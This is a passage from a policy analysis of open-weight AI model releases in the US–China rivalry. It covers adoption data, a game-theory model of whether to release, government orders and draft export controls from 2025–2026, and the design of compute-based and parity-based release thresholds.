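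A late publisher can do well for the same reason. To compare models fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b long after Qwen and Llama were established, yet it had 19 times as many downloads as that reference model after a week and 20 times as many after six months. By spring 2026, OpenAI's handful of open models had more monthly downloads than all the models Mistral had published combined.

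Qwen may hold its lead longer than Llama did. Alibaba has published more than 460 models in many sizes and updates them often. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, written at the start of 2026, overtaking Qwen in overall adoption that year looked impossible. But Qwen's growth shows what a company can gain by continually publishing good models, rather than by publishing first.

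### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba knows the value of open adoption well, but it has not settled on a release policy. It kept its top Qwen 3.6 model closed, then published weights for Qwen 3.8. One Qwen 3.8 model, Qwen3.8-27B, came out in August 2026 and received over 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, a record for the site. In November, Alibaba kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed.

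Alibaba went back to a closed flagship three months after a record-breaking release, which suggests that publishing the best model did not bring a large and lasting gain. It is likely using small open models to keep developers within the Qwen family while the closed flagship earns money. This could plausibly work, since small models make up a large share of total downloads.

Alibaba's choices are weaker evidence of how much China gains, because the company receives little of the benefit when its models win goodwill for China or force an American competitor to cut prices. Publication could therefore be worth more to Beijing than to Alibaba, in which case the government might want to encourage releases the company would not choose to make.

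### The argument that America must publish

Several American groups argue that the United States will lose influence unless it publishes more open-weight models. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, warns that America's focus on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* cites a government order in June 2026 that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown began. According to R Street, developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use whatever is available, which is increasingly Chinese.

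The episode gives foreign customers a good reason to want a model that nobody can switch off. But R Street offers no figures on how many moved to GLM-5.2, or how many came back after the 18 days. It also expects that China may restrict foreign access to its best models, and says American open models could then be the only ones neither government controls. That prospect would tempt American companies to publish just when China held back.

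In July, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It urges the government to avoid premature restrictions that would "drive innovation overseas", and recommends open weights because they protect customers from being locked into a single provider. That protection benefits customers, but it undercuts the idea that publication captures them, since the same freedom that lets American firms easily leave an American provider would let firms in Nairobi leave a Chinese one.

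Hugging Face, Mozilla and Interconnects, which supply much of the adoption data, all signed the letter and have an interest in showing that open models matter. Their figures still support a more modest version of the argument. A country whose open models fall behind loses much of its share within a year or two. It can win users back with a better model, and in the meantime it can keep publishing models that pose little danger.

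### How large a gain the data support

Nobody has observed what a country gains by being the only one to publish, because American and Chinese companies have both published throughout. The closest case is the period after Meta's decline, when China's share of new derivatives and of open-model traffic on OpenRouter reached about 70%. A country with no serious competitor might reach a higher share.

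Open models can have a large share of use without bringing in much money. If they handled a third of all requests, as on Vercel, at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would account for only about 5% of spending, and hosts in other countries would take part of that. This rough estimate leaves out cloud sales and the pressure on rivals' prices, which may be worth more to China than the direct revenue.

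The data therefore support a moderate adoption gain that lasts a year or two and depends on further good releases, not a permanent capture of the world's developers. The gain is probably smaller for the few models dangerous enough to withhold, since a country can keep most of its downloads by publishing its other models. In the release game, a smaller gain from publishing alone (*a*) makes restraint easier. With a harm of 3, the game was a prisoner's dilemma when *a* was 4, but it becomes an assurance game if *a* is 2. A government that values influence highly could still be tempted to publish, and download counts are a poor measure of how much influence adoption brings.

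## What Washington and Beijing have done since 2025

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly stopped the release of open-weight models since January 2025, though a government that feared these models would have good reason to do so if publication brings only a moderate gain in adoption. Washington has restricted foreign access to two closed American models and told most of its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's models. Beijing has drafted export controls that would allow most open releases. Some of these moves responded to the other country, but domestic concerns explain at least as much of what the two governments did.

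### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Webster, a Stanford specialist in Chinese technology policy, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that R1 revealed a smaller Chinese lag than people abroad had assumed, and that it probably surprised many officials in Beijing too.

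DeepSeek probably had commercial reasons to publish. Webster points out that open release helps Chinese start-ups attract investment and talent, and that companies with few advanced chips struggle to serve users while also training their next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of those users on their own machines. American export controls contribute to the chip shortage, so they may have encouraged the releases that later worried Washington.

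In July 2025 the White House supported open weights in its AI Action Plan. In a passage quoted in Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), it saw "geostrategic value" in American open models because businesses and researchers around the world could build on them. Under the plan, developers would decide whether to release each model, and the federal government would create a supportive environment. The White House also proposed a better market for computing power, in which buyers could agree prices in advance, as they do for commodities.

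The plan was partly a response to China. Officials in Washington were disturbed that American start-ups were using DeepSeek's model. In the release game, a state whose rival has already published does better by publishing too, and the plan's support for American open models fits that reasoning. But some officials drew the opposite lesson and worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. The plan also had a domestic cause, since Meta and other companies had campaigned for open models under the Biden administration, which people in the industry saw as less friendly to them.

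The administration also considered restricting Chinese models that year. One proposed order would have let American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

Chinese specialists had begun to worry about open weights before any American restriction gave them a reason to. In October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) described a new Chinese roadmap for technical standards that showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

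### The June 2026 orders

Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws changed the discussion in both capitals. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary government review of new models. The review began on 2 July. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the order also covers "open-source scanning and deconfliction", which may refer to open-source software in general rather than model weights. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official did not rule out further action on Chinese open models. The official spoke on 14 July, two days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so the idea of further action predates that launch.

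On 12 June the US government took a much harsher step, ordering Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might misuse the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos.

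The Next Web reports that the order was the first American export control aimed at specific AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have covered closed models as a class, but the Trump administration withdrew it. Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that worried the government. People more often use this substitute argument to defend open weights, but Anthropic applied it to a closed model.

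Washington issued the order because China might use American models, not because of anything China had published. The order also doesn't explain why Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, since a company can't train such a model overnight and there is no evidence that Z.ai moved the date. It shows how quickly Washington will act when it fears a capability, even when doing so badly hurts an American company. Washington could act this way only because the models ran on Anthropic's own servers.

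### Beijing's talks with its developers

At about the same time, China's Ministry of Commerce was asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models. Three people familiar with the meetings described them to Reuters in early July. Two said the discussion covered open as well as closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

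*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector*, from the Washington think tank FDD, describes the proposal as mirroring the American controls on Anthropic. This is possible, since the meetings took place over roughly the month before 7 July. But Beijing had been tightening control over AI companies since the spring. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China, and in early June the authorities issued new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. The American controls may have made restrictions on models seem more normal, but they did not start Beijing's policy.

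Mythos itself probably mattered more than the order. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that it could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said China needs a Mythos of its own. Fear of Mythos gives Beijing a reason to build and guard such a model, but a weaker reason to stop publishing the less capable models that Chinese companies had at the time.

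Later in July, the Financial Times reported that the ministry had asked companies about more specific measures, according to The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*. They included limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights, restricting transfers of training data, and stopping foreign chipmakers from producing advanced chips to Chinese designs.

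A limit on foreign downloads would in practice mean not publishing the weights at all, because anyone in China who had the files could send them abroad. Chinese legal experts had discussed something close to this in May. Under their proposal, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised, developers would file a notice for basic open-source tools, undergo a security review for more advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive models unpublished or inside China.

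TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that industry participants warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls. Analysts at Trivium China, a research firm, saw Beijing limiting the spread of its open models abroad just as Washington moved to limit their entry into the United States. Both policies would reduce what China gains from foreign adoption, so Beijing could give up less by restricting releases, even without an agreement.

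### Kimi K3 and Xi's speech

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. According to The Wire China, within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a leaderboard for coding website interfaces, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5. Xi Jinping told the conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

Webster reads the speech as showing that the government wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them, whereas many observers took it as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risk. Xi presented four views on AI. The first called for openness, but the second called for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. He has regularly paired development with security since at least 2014,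 and the phrase about open source comes from a 2017 plan that predates today's language models.

The wording has a long history, so Xi was probably not responding to the June order or the American debate. That history also limits what anyone can learn from the speech, since an official could cite it to support either permitting or stopping a release.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, even though the ministry had been discussing limits with other companies for weeks. Webster argues that Beijing could have prevented this by legal or other means, so officials cannot have thought the risk unacceptable. That is probably right, but the inference is weaker because Beijing was still consulting companies about rules that might cover only future models.

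### The American debate over a ban

Kimi K3 did provoke a clear reaction in the United States. Around 20 July, reports appeared that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Four days later, 77 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed the open letter defending open weights, and the number of signatories later passed 200. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to Kimi K3 and calls Anthropic its most prominent holdout. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its closed models from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, according to the trade site PPC Land.

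Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most threatening model might be one trained in secret.

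He also fears that criminals will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and considers open models potentially riskier because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using open models would not help, because law-abiding businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

In the release game, such a ban lowers China's adoption gain *a* and leaves the harm *h* unchanged. With a gain of 4 and a harm of 3, China benefits even if it is the only one to publish. Barring American businesses from using Chinese models would change that only if American users supplied more than a quarter of the gain. That is possible, but the federal government would have to enforce the ban on thousands of companies that can download the files in minutes.

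Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case.

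He added that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thought this possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. His proposals are in tension because he asks Washington to slow China's progress while asking Beijing to trust a shared system of tests. Beijing could still accept the tests, but it would have reason to suspect that they were another way of holding it back.

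The London law firm Mishcon de Reya criticised the position on similar grounds. It argues that Anthropic sells models to the US government, including for defence, so Anthropic's objection is to the wrong state having powerful AI. The firm says this may be correct as American policy but is not a safety argument. The criticism has more force against the chip controls than against mandatory testing, which would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

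In late July, during this debate, the Department of Homeland Security ordered most civilian federal agencies to stop using DeepSeek, but it did not make the order public until 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The order covers DeepSeek's models and any technology developed with them, and the department did not name the threats that prompted it, according to a BBC report cited in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). American companies could still use the models, and DeepSeek could still publish new ones.

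### The August exemption

In August the White House showed companies the framework for its voluntary reviews. A developer would give the government a model 30 days before release, and until then it would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

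If the aim were to limit misuse, this would be backwards, because a company can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but can't withdraw published weights. Read literally, the definition would even let a developer avoid the review by deciding to publish its model's weights.

The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. The best American open models are well behind the closed frontier, so exempting them adds little risk for now and avoids burdening companies that Washington wants to encourage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it fears Chinese competition.

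The exemption was not a concession to Beijing either. Joseph Hoefer, who follows AI policy for the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said that a voluntary scheme was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models. Other measures remained available. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would bar Americans from dealing with them without a licence, and security agencies had considered an official warning against using their models. Even so, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected the exemption to give Chinese developers a boost that the administration probably did not want.

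### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one part of the catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export, and the other lists technologies that companies may export subject to restrictions.

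The proposed bans include AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the proposed restrictions include AI-assisted searches for software flaws. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, reports that the bans would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

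The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), excludes any technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry's answers to journalists, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), explain how it would treat various ways of taking AI abroad.

| Way of taking AI abroad | Treatment in the draft |
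|---|---|
| Selling access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the company applies |
| Running a restricted model on the company's own foreign cloud | Automatic licence available |
| Other installations of a restricted model abroad | Within the controls |

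A Chinese company could therefore face more scrutiny for installing a restricted model on one foreign customer's machines than for publishing it to the world. This is easier to explain if Beijing values foreign adoption and wants to keep it than if it is trying to protect a national asset or prevent misuse, because publication gives away more of the asset and makes misuse easier.

The draft is also much milder than the limits on downloads that the ministry had discussed in July. Officials say they listened to the main companies before writing it, and the industry's warnings may have had some effect. Still, the draft treats open-source release as a kind of export that needs a licence, even if an automatic one. Beijing could later stop a particular release by withdrawing the automatic licence or moving the technology to the banned list.

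Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. Public comment closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December.

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. It cites other major economies' export controls as a precedent. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions rivalry with Washington and concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks, and notes that the two governments had opened an AI dialogue only a month earlier. The Financial Times had reported in July that the next revision of the catalogue might include new limits, so Beijing had been preparing something of this kind for at least three months.

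Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, warned that Washington might soon retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The United States announced the DeepSeek ban three days after the draft appeared, but Homeland Security had issued its order in July, so the government could at most have timed the announcement as a reply. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) connects the ban with long-standing American complaints about distillation.

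China's commerce ministry responded by calling the ban discriminatory and promising "all necessary measures", but it also urged Washington to make good use of the new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The same statement condemned recent sanctions over trade secrets. Those sanctions were unrelated to open weights and targeted five Chinese companies that Washington linked to a former Google engineer, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

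### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

Webster expects Beijing to curb open releases only if the risks it can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

Webster doubts some observers' prediction that the Communist Party will act against open models once they help dissidents organise. Reaching large numbers of people in China requires using platforms that verify identity and monitor users. Developers also train some political restrictions into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Discontent strong enough to overcome these obstacles would threaten the party even without AI.

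He thinks cyberattack is a more plausible trigger. A Chinese model that helped criminals or hostile states attack Chinese systems would do direct damage, and one that caused a disaster elsewhere could bring recriminations like those over Covid. But China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, so it is hard to say which new ability would change its officials' minds. A dangerous attacker also needs expertise and computing power, so a release would have to empower someone who has the skill and motive to attack China and lacks only the software.

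That argument works better for foreign intelligence services than for ordinary criminals. An already capable state gains little from another open model, but a moderately skilled gang could gain much more, and Commey's model suggests that such opportunists can matter more than sophisticated attackers. Webster may therefore underestimate how much harm an open model could do even if it doesn't transform any single enemy's abilities.

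A demonstration that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon might also persuade Beijing to restrict open releases. Mark Witzke, a US–China technology policy researcher, told the South China Morning Post that as open models approach the biological and cyber risks of Mythos, China may conclude, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026). Webster agrees this could happen but notes that Beijing could instead require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Officials might consider such measures sufficient even if outside experts did not. Users can easily remove refusals from an open model, so filtering the training data is more promising than training models to refuse.

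Webster's last explanation is that a country close behind the leader can learn of dangers from the leader's experience. He puts the gap between the best Chinese open models and the best American ones at roughly six months. Several Chinese experts told him that if advanced AI behaves dangerously, the Americans will probably find out first. Beijing would then have time to block a release, or could learn from the American response and go ahead with extra precautions.

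An example from the release game shows how much such a warning could be worth to China. Suppose that China gains 4 by publishing alone, and that its officials think there is an 80% chance that the harm is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 10. The expected harm is 2.8, so publishing is worth 1.2 on average. If China could learn the true harm from American experience before deciding, it would publish only in the mild case, and its average gain would rise to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Moving second would therefore be worth an extra 1.2 to China, doubling its expected gain.

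However, the warning has to arrive before the release. If Chinese developers match an American model after four months, as GLM-5.2 did in one set of British cyber tests, and a serious incident takes six months to come to light, the weights will already have been public for two months. American experience is also a better guide to some dangers than to others. A closed model that misbehaves on its own can reveal a problem that an open model would share. But if filters on a closed model stop most criminals from misusing it, its record is little help in predicting what those criminals would do with open weights.

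OpenAI's July disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in partly tested the idea. Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight models afterwards, and Beijing let them. Either officials did not see the incident as relevant to Chinese models, or they thought existing precautions were enough.

Webster adds that companies may close their models without a government order. He thinks Alibaba kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons, and notes that when Alibaba published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, it sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that hosted the model. He also warns against treating Beijing's tolerance as a puzzle, because it is puzzling only to people who expected a crackdown, and they may have been wrong about what Chinese leaders fear.

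### Which game each government seems to be playing

The three games predict different behaviour, though the difference between two of them is hard to observe.

| Game a government believes it is in | If its rival withholds | If its rival publishes | Gains from a joint limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Publishes | Publishes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Publishes | Publishes | Yes |
| Assurance game | Withholds | Publishes | Yes |

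American companies have kept their strongest models closed throughout this period, so Beijing has faced something close to a rival that withholds, yet it has still let Chinese companies publish. This suggests that the two countries are not in an assurance game, at least for the models released so far. The October draft, which would grant automatic licences for open-source release, is further evidence against one.

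It is harder to tell whether Beijing sees a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, because it would release open weights in either case. In October the commerce ministry called for dialogue on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control, which slightly suggests that Beijing sees a dilemma, but a general call for dialogue commits it to nothing. For current models, Beijing seems more likely to see a deadlock, because a government that thought open releases were doing serious harm would probably have made the licences less automatic. It appears not to have decided about stronger models.

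Washington also behaves as if it saw a deadlock over open models. It has promoted them since July 2025 and left them out of its reviews. But the June order shows that it considers a Mythos-level capability dangerous in foreign hands, and publishing the weights would make that capability available to anyone. If an American company proposed this, the government would probably object whatever China was doing. A state with a much stronger model should object when release would add a lot of harm. No American company has tried, so it is unclear how the August exemption and the June order would work together.

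All of this is weak evidence of what either government wants. Companies made the release decisions, and a government that allows a release may approve of it, be undecided or be slow to act. Neither government has acted as a single player. In late July one American department ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek while the White House was preparing to exempt open models from review. China's commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign downloads in the same month that Xi praised open source.

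A state that can expect a concession in return for restraint also has reason to look more eager to publish than it is. Beijing might, for example, get looser chip controls from Washington for holding back models it was going to withhold anyway. Washington has a similar incentive to talk up American open models before any negotiation.

Better evidence would be a government stopping a release its own company wanted to make, at a real commercial cost, while the rival country was holding back comparable models. China's final export catalogue could provide the first such case if the ministry refused a company a licence to publish a model that was ready for release.

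## Thresholds for withholding, fixed or tied to the rival's releases

A government that wanted to block only the most dangerous releases would need a rule for identifying them. It could set a fixed threshold, forbidding publication of any model above a stated amount of training compute or a stated score on a test. Or it could let the threshold move with what other developers have already published, on the grounds that releasing an ability that is already available does little extra harm. Once a rival has released a model above a fixed threshold, that threshold becomes harder to maintain than a moving one, but a moving threshold can keep rising as developers publish more capable models.

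### Fixed thresholds

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to limit because developers plan it in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American export regulation usually called the Diffusion Rule, counts six operations per parameter for each piece of training data in a simple model. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on about 17 trillion pieces of data would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶, operations.

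A fixed limit on training compute weakens as training methods improve, because compute is only an indirect measure of ability. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 could be matched in 2027 with 2.5 × 10²⁵. A fixed limit between those two figures would block the release of the first model but allow the second. A limit on tested ability doesn't weaken in this way, but it requires someone to run the tests.

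Either kind of fixed threshold requires a government to withhold regardless of what its rival does. In the release game with a harm of 3, a government that withholds after its rival has published gets −5, compared with −2.5 if it also publishes. It would be under strong pressure to abandon the threshold. If it kept the threshold, the rival could publish alone and gain 1 without fear of a response.

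A fixed threshold is easier to defend when the rival is far behind, because no substitute will appear for a long time. It also suits abilities for which a second open model would add a lot of harm, because withholding is better even after the rival has released its own.

### How the Diffusion Rule followed open models

The Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, combined a fixed threshold with a moving one. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Companies based in 18 close partners of the United States could receive these weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally refuse licences for most other destinations. The rule added no restriction on access through an app or API.

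Published weights were exempt, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. For example, small research groups could use them to study safety, and small companies had used them to build leading translation tools.

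The exemption also covered retrained versions of published models, as long as the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

A further clause exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to steal or divert a closed model if a stronger one was free to download. To apply the clause, an exporter would identify the most advanced open model using a combination of widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train an equally capable model. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt.

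The effective limit was therefore the higher of 10²⁶ operations and this estimate. In January 2025 the fixed figure applied. If a later open model had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the limit would have tripled.

The text also specified that the estimate should not fall when training methods improved. If a new method halved the compute needed in this example to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would stay at 3 × 10²⁶. A company using the new method could train a closed model with 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, almost twice what it would take to match the best open model, and export it without a licence. The bureau wanted to give exporters certainty, but its rule let the exemption cover models stronger than any open model. Private methods could have the same effect, since the bureau noted that they let closed developers get more ability from the same compute.

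The rule dealt more carefully with distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data towards the model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on the outputs of a closed model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, would count as at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ and need a licence. This closed a gap in a simple compute limit, though a company that had secretly distilled a competitor's model would be unlikely to report it.

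The moving limit applied only to closed models, so the rule did not restrain publication. The bureau could stop a company from sending closed weights to a customer in Brazil, for example, but the company could still publish the same weights worldwide. Because the rule also covered closed models trained abroad with American chips, it gave some foreign developers the same reason to publish. A Chinese release would have relaxed American controls as much as an American one.

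In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so no one found out how the moving limit would have worked in practice. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

### The ceiling proposed in July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Washington Post reported an idea that would have eased open releases by American companies up to the level of the leading Chinese open models. This moving threshold is a parity ceiling, a rule that lets a state's developers publish models only up to the level the rival has already published.

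Semafor reported on 15 July that American developers of open models, such as Reflection AI, had pitched the administration a framework for such models, and that there was talk of an executive order. A week later, Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* described an administration under pressure from both sides. Officials had delayed the strongest American models because they feared hackers would use them. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump adviser, was arguing that America would lose the race if it required approval before release. It was still unclear whether the government would take new action.

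The ceiling does not appear to have become policy. Axios reported that the framework for voluntary reviews the White House presented in August left out open models entirely. Easing releases up to a ceiling makes sense only if something restricts releases above it, and the framework did not restrict any.

Support for stronger American open models outlasted the proposal. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. The report's first recommendation was to build one.

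### What a parity ceiling would achieve

A parity ceiling makes a government's restraint conditional on its rival's. If China holds back, the ceiling does not rise and American companies hold back too. If China publishes a stronger model, American companies are allowed to match it. With the numbers used earlier, matching recovers 3 in users and influence and adds only 0.5 in harm.

The prospect of a matching American release could also deter China from publishing first. In the release game with a harm of 3, publishing first benefits the publisher only if it has the market to itself for more than five-sixths of the time before the next generation of models. If a new generation arrives every six months, an American company would have to respond within five months. That should be feasible, since the leading American companies already have stronger closed models and could publish a weaker version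 of one.

A ceiling permits American companies to publish their weights but doesn't require it, and a company that earns its money by selling access may prefer to keep its weights private. China has little reason to fear a response that no American company intends to make. The deterrent would also fail if Beijing thought the harm was small, as it seems to for current models. China would then publish regardless of what America did, and the American ceiling would rise to match.

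Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes requiring any laboratory that accepts protection from antitrust law to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. Leading American laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. The think tank argues that a chief reason developers choose Chinese models is that American open releases are irregular and therefore hard to plan around.

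This would probably win back more users than a parity ceiling, under which American releases would be only as regular as Chinese ones. However, it would give up the conditional restraint, because a laboratory would have to publish any model that passed the evaluations, even if China had stopped publishing. The two could work together if the duty to publish applied only up to the level China had reached.

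If both governments adopted parity ceilings, they could also freeze the public level without negotiating. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 100 on some test of dangerous ability and the best American one scores 80. American companies may publish up to 100. Chinese companies may publish only up to 80 until an American open model scores higher, and nobody may go above 100. This would restrict China far more at first because it has the stronger open models, so Beijing would have little reason to adopt such a rule unless it wanted the freeze or got something in return.

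### How the ceiling rises

If only one country has a parity ceiling, the other country's least cautious developer sets the level for both, and that level could change quickly. If Moonshot's Kimi K3 and then Kimi K3.1 Pro had set an American ceiling, the permitted score on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws would have more than doubled in just over three months, even though Moonshot weakened the newer model before publishing it.

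A parity ceiling might lead an American government to permit the release of models with abilities it had recently tried to keep from foreigners. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told Duncan in July that a Chinese open-weight model would match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. If he is right, the ceiling would soon allow American companies to publish models with Mythos-level hacking skills.

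If the ceiling is tied to Chinese releases, American companies could help raise it by selling access to their closed models. A Chinese company could use that access to distill a model and publish the result, which would allow American companies to publish the same abilities themselves.

The ceiling also never falls, because nobody can withdraw the weights that set it. Even if a release turned out to be a mistake, models with the same capabilities would still be permitted. With a fixed threshold, a government could lower the limit for later models. How much this matters depends on the danger. Software companies can fix the flaws a model can find, so a given level of hacking skill may do less harm a year after release than on the first day. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon might remain dangerous for much longer.

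A government could limit the rise by combining the two designs, letting its developers match the rival only up to a fixed cap. Since matching does not change the harm from the rival's own release, the cap is worthwhile only where the added harm from a second model would outweigh the users and influence the state would gain. That is most likely when the two models differ more than their scores suggest. A cap could also help deter the rival if the rival had its own, but the cap would then depend on an agreement.

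### Competitor clauses in company frameworks

Some AI companies have written a similar condition into their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

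The last condition makes the clause stricter than a parity ceiling, which allows a full match. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. Suppose three developers' safeguards rate 10, 8 and 2 on some scale. If the first two had such a clause, both could eventually lower theirs to just above 2.

Publishing weights could trigger the clause almost automatically, because users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A sufficiently capable Chinese release could therefore give an American company grounds to relax the safeguards on a closed model. The company could restore those safeguards later, but if a government let its developers match the release by publishing weights, it could not recall them.

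DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 also refers to other developers' models, because its strictest condition applies to models that reach the global frontier in a risk area. If that frontier includes closed models, the condition would not cover a model several months behind the best of them, even if it were far more dangerous than any open model already released. A moving threshold limits the harm from new releases only if it is tied to what attackers can already download.

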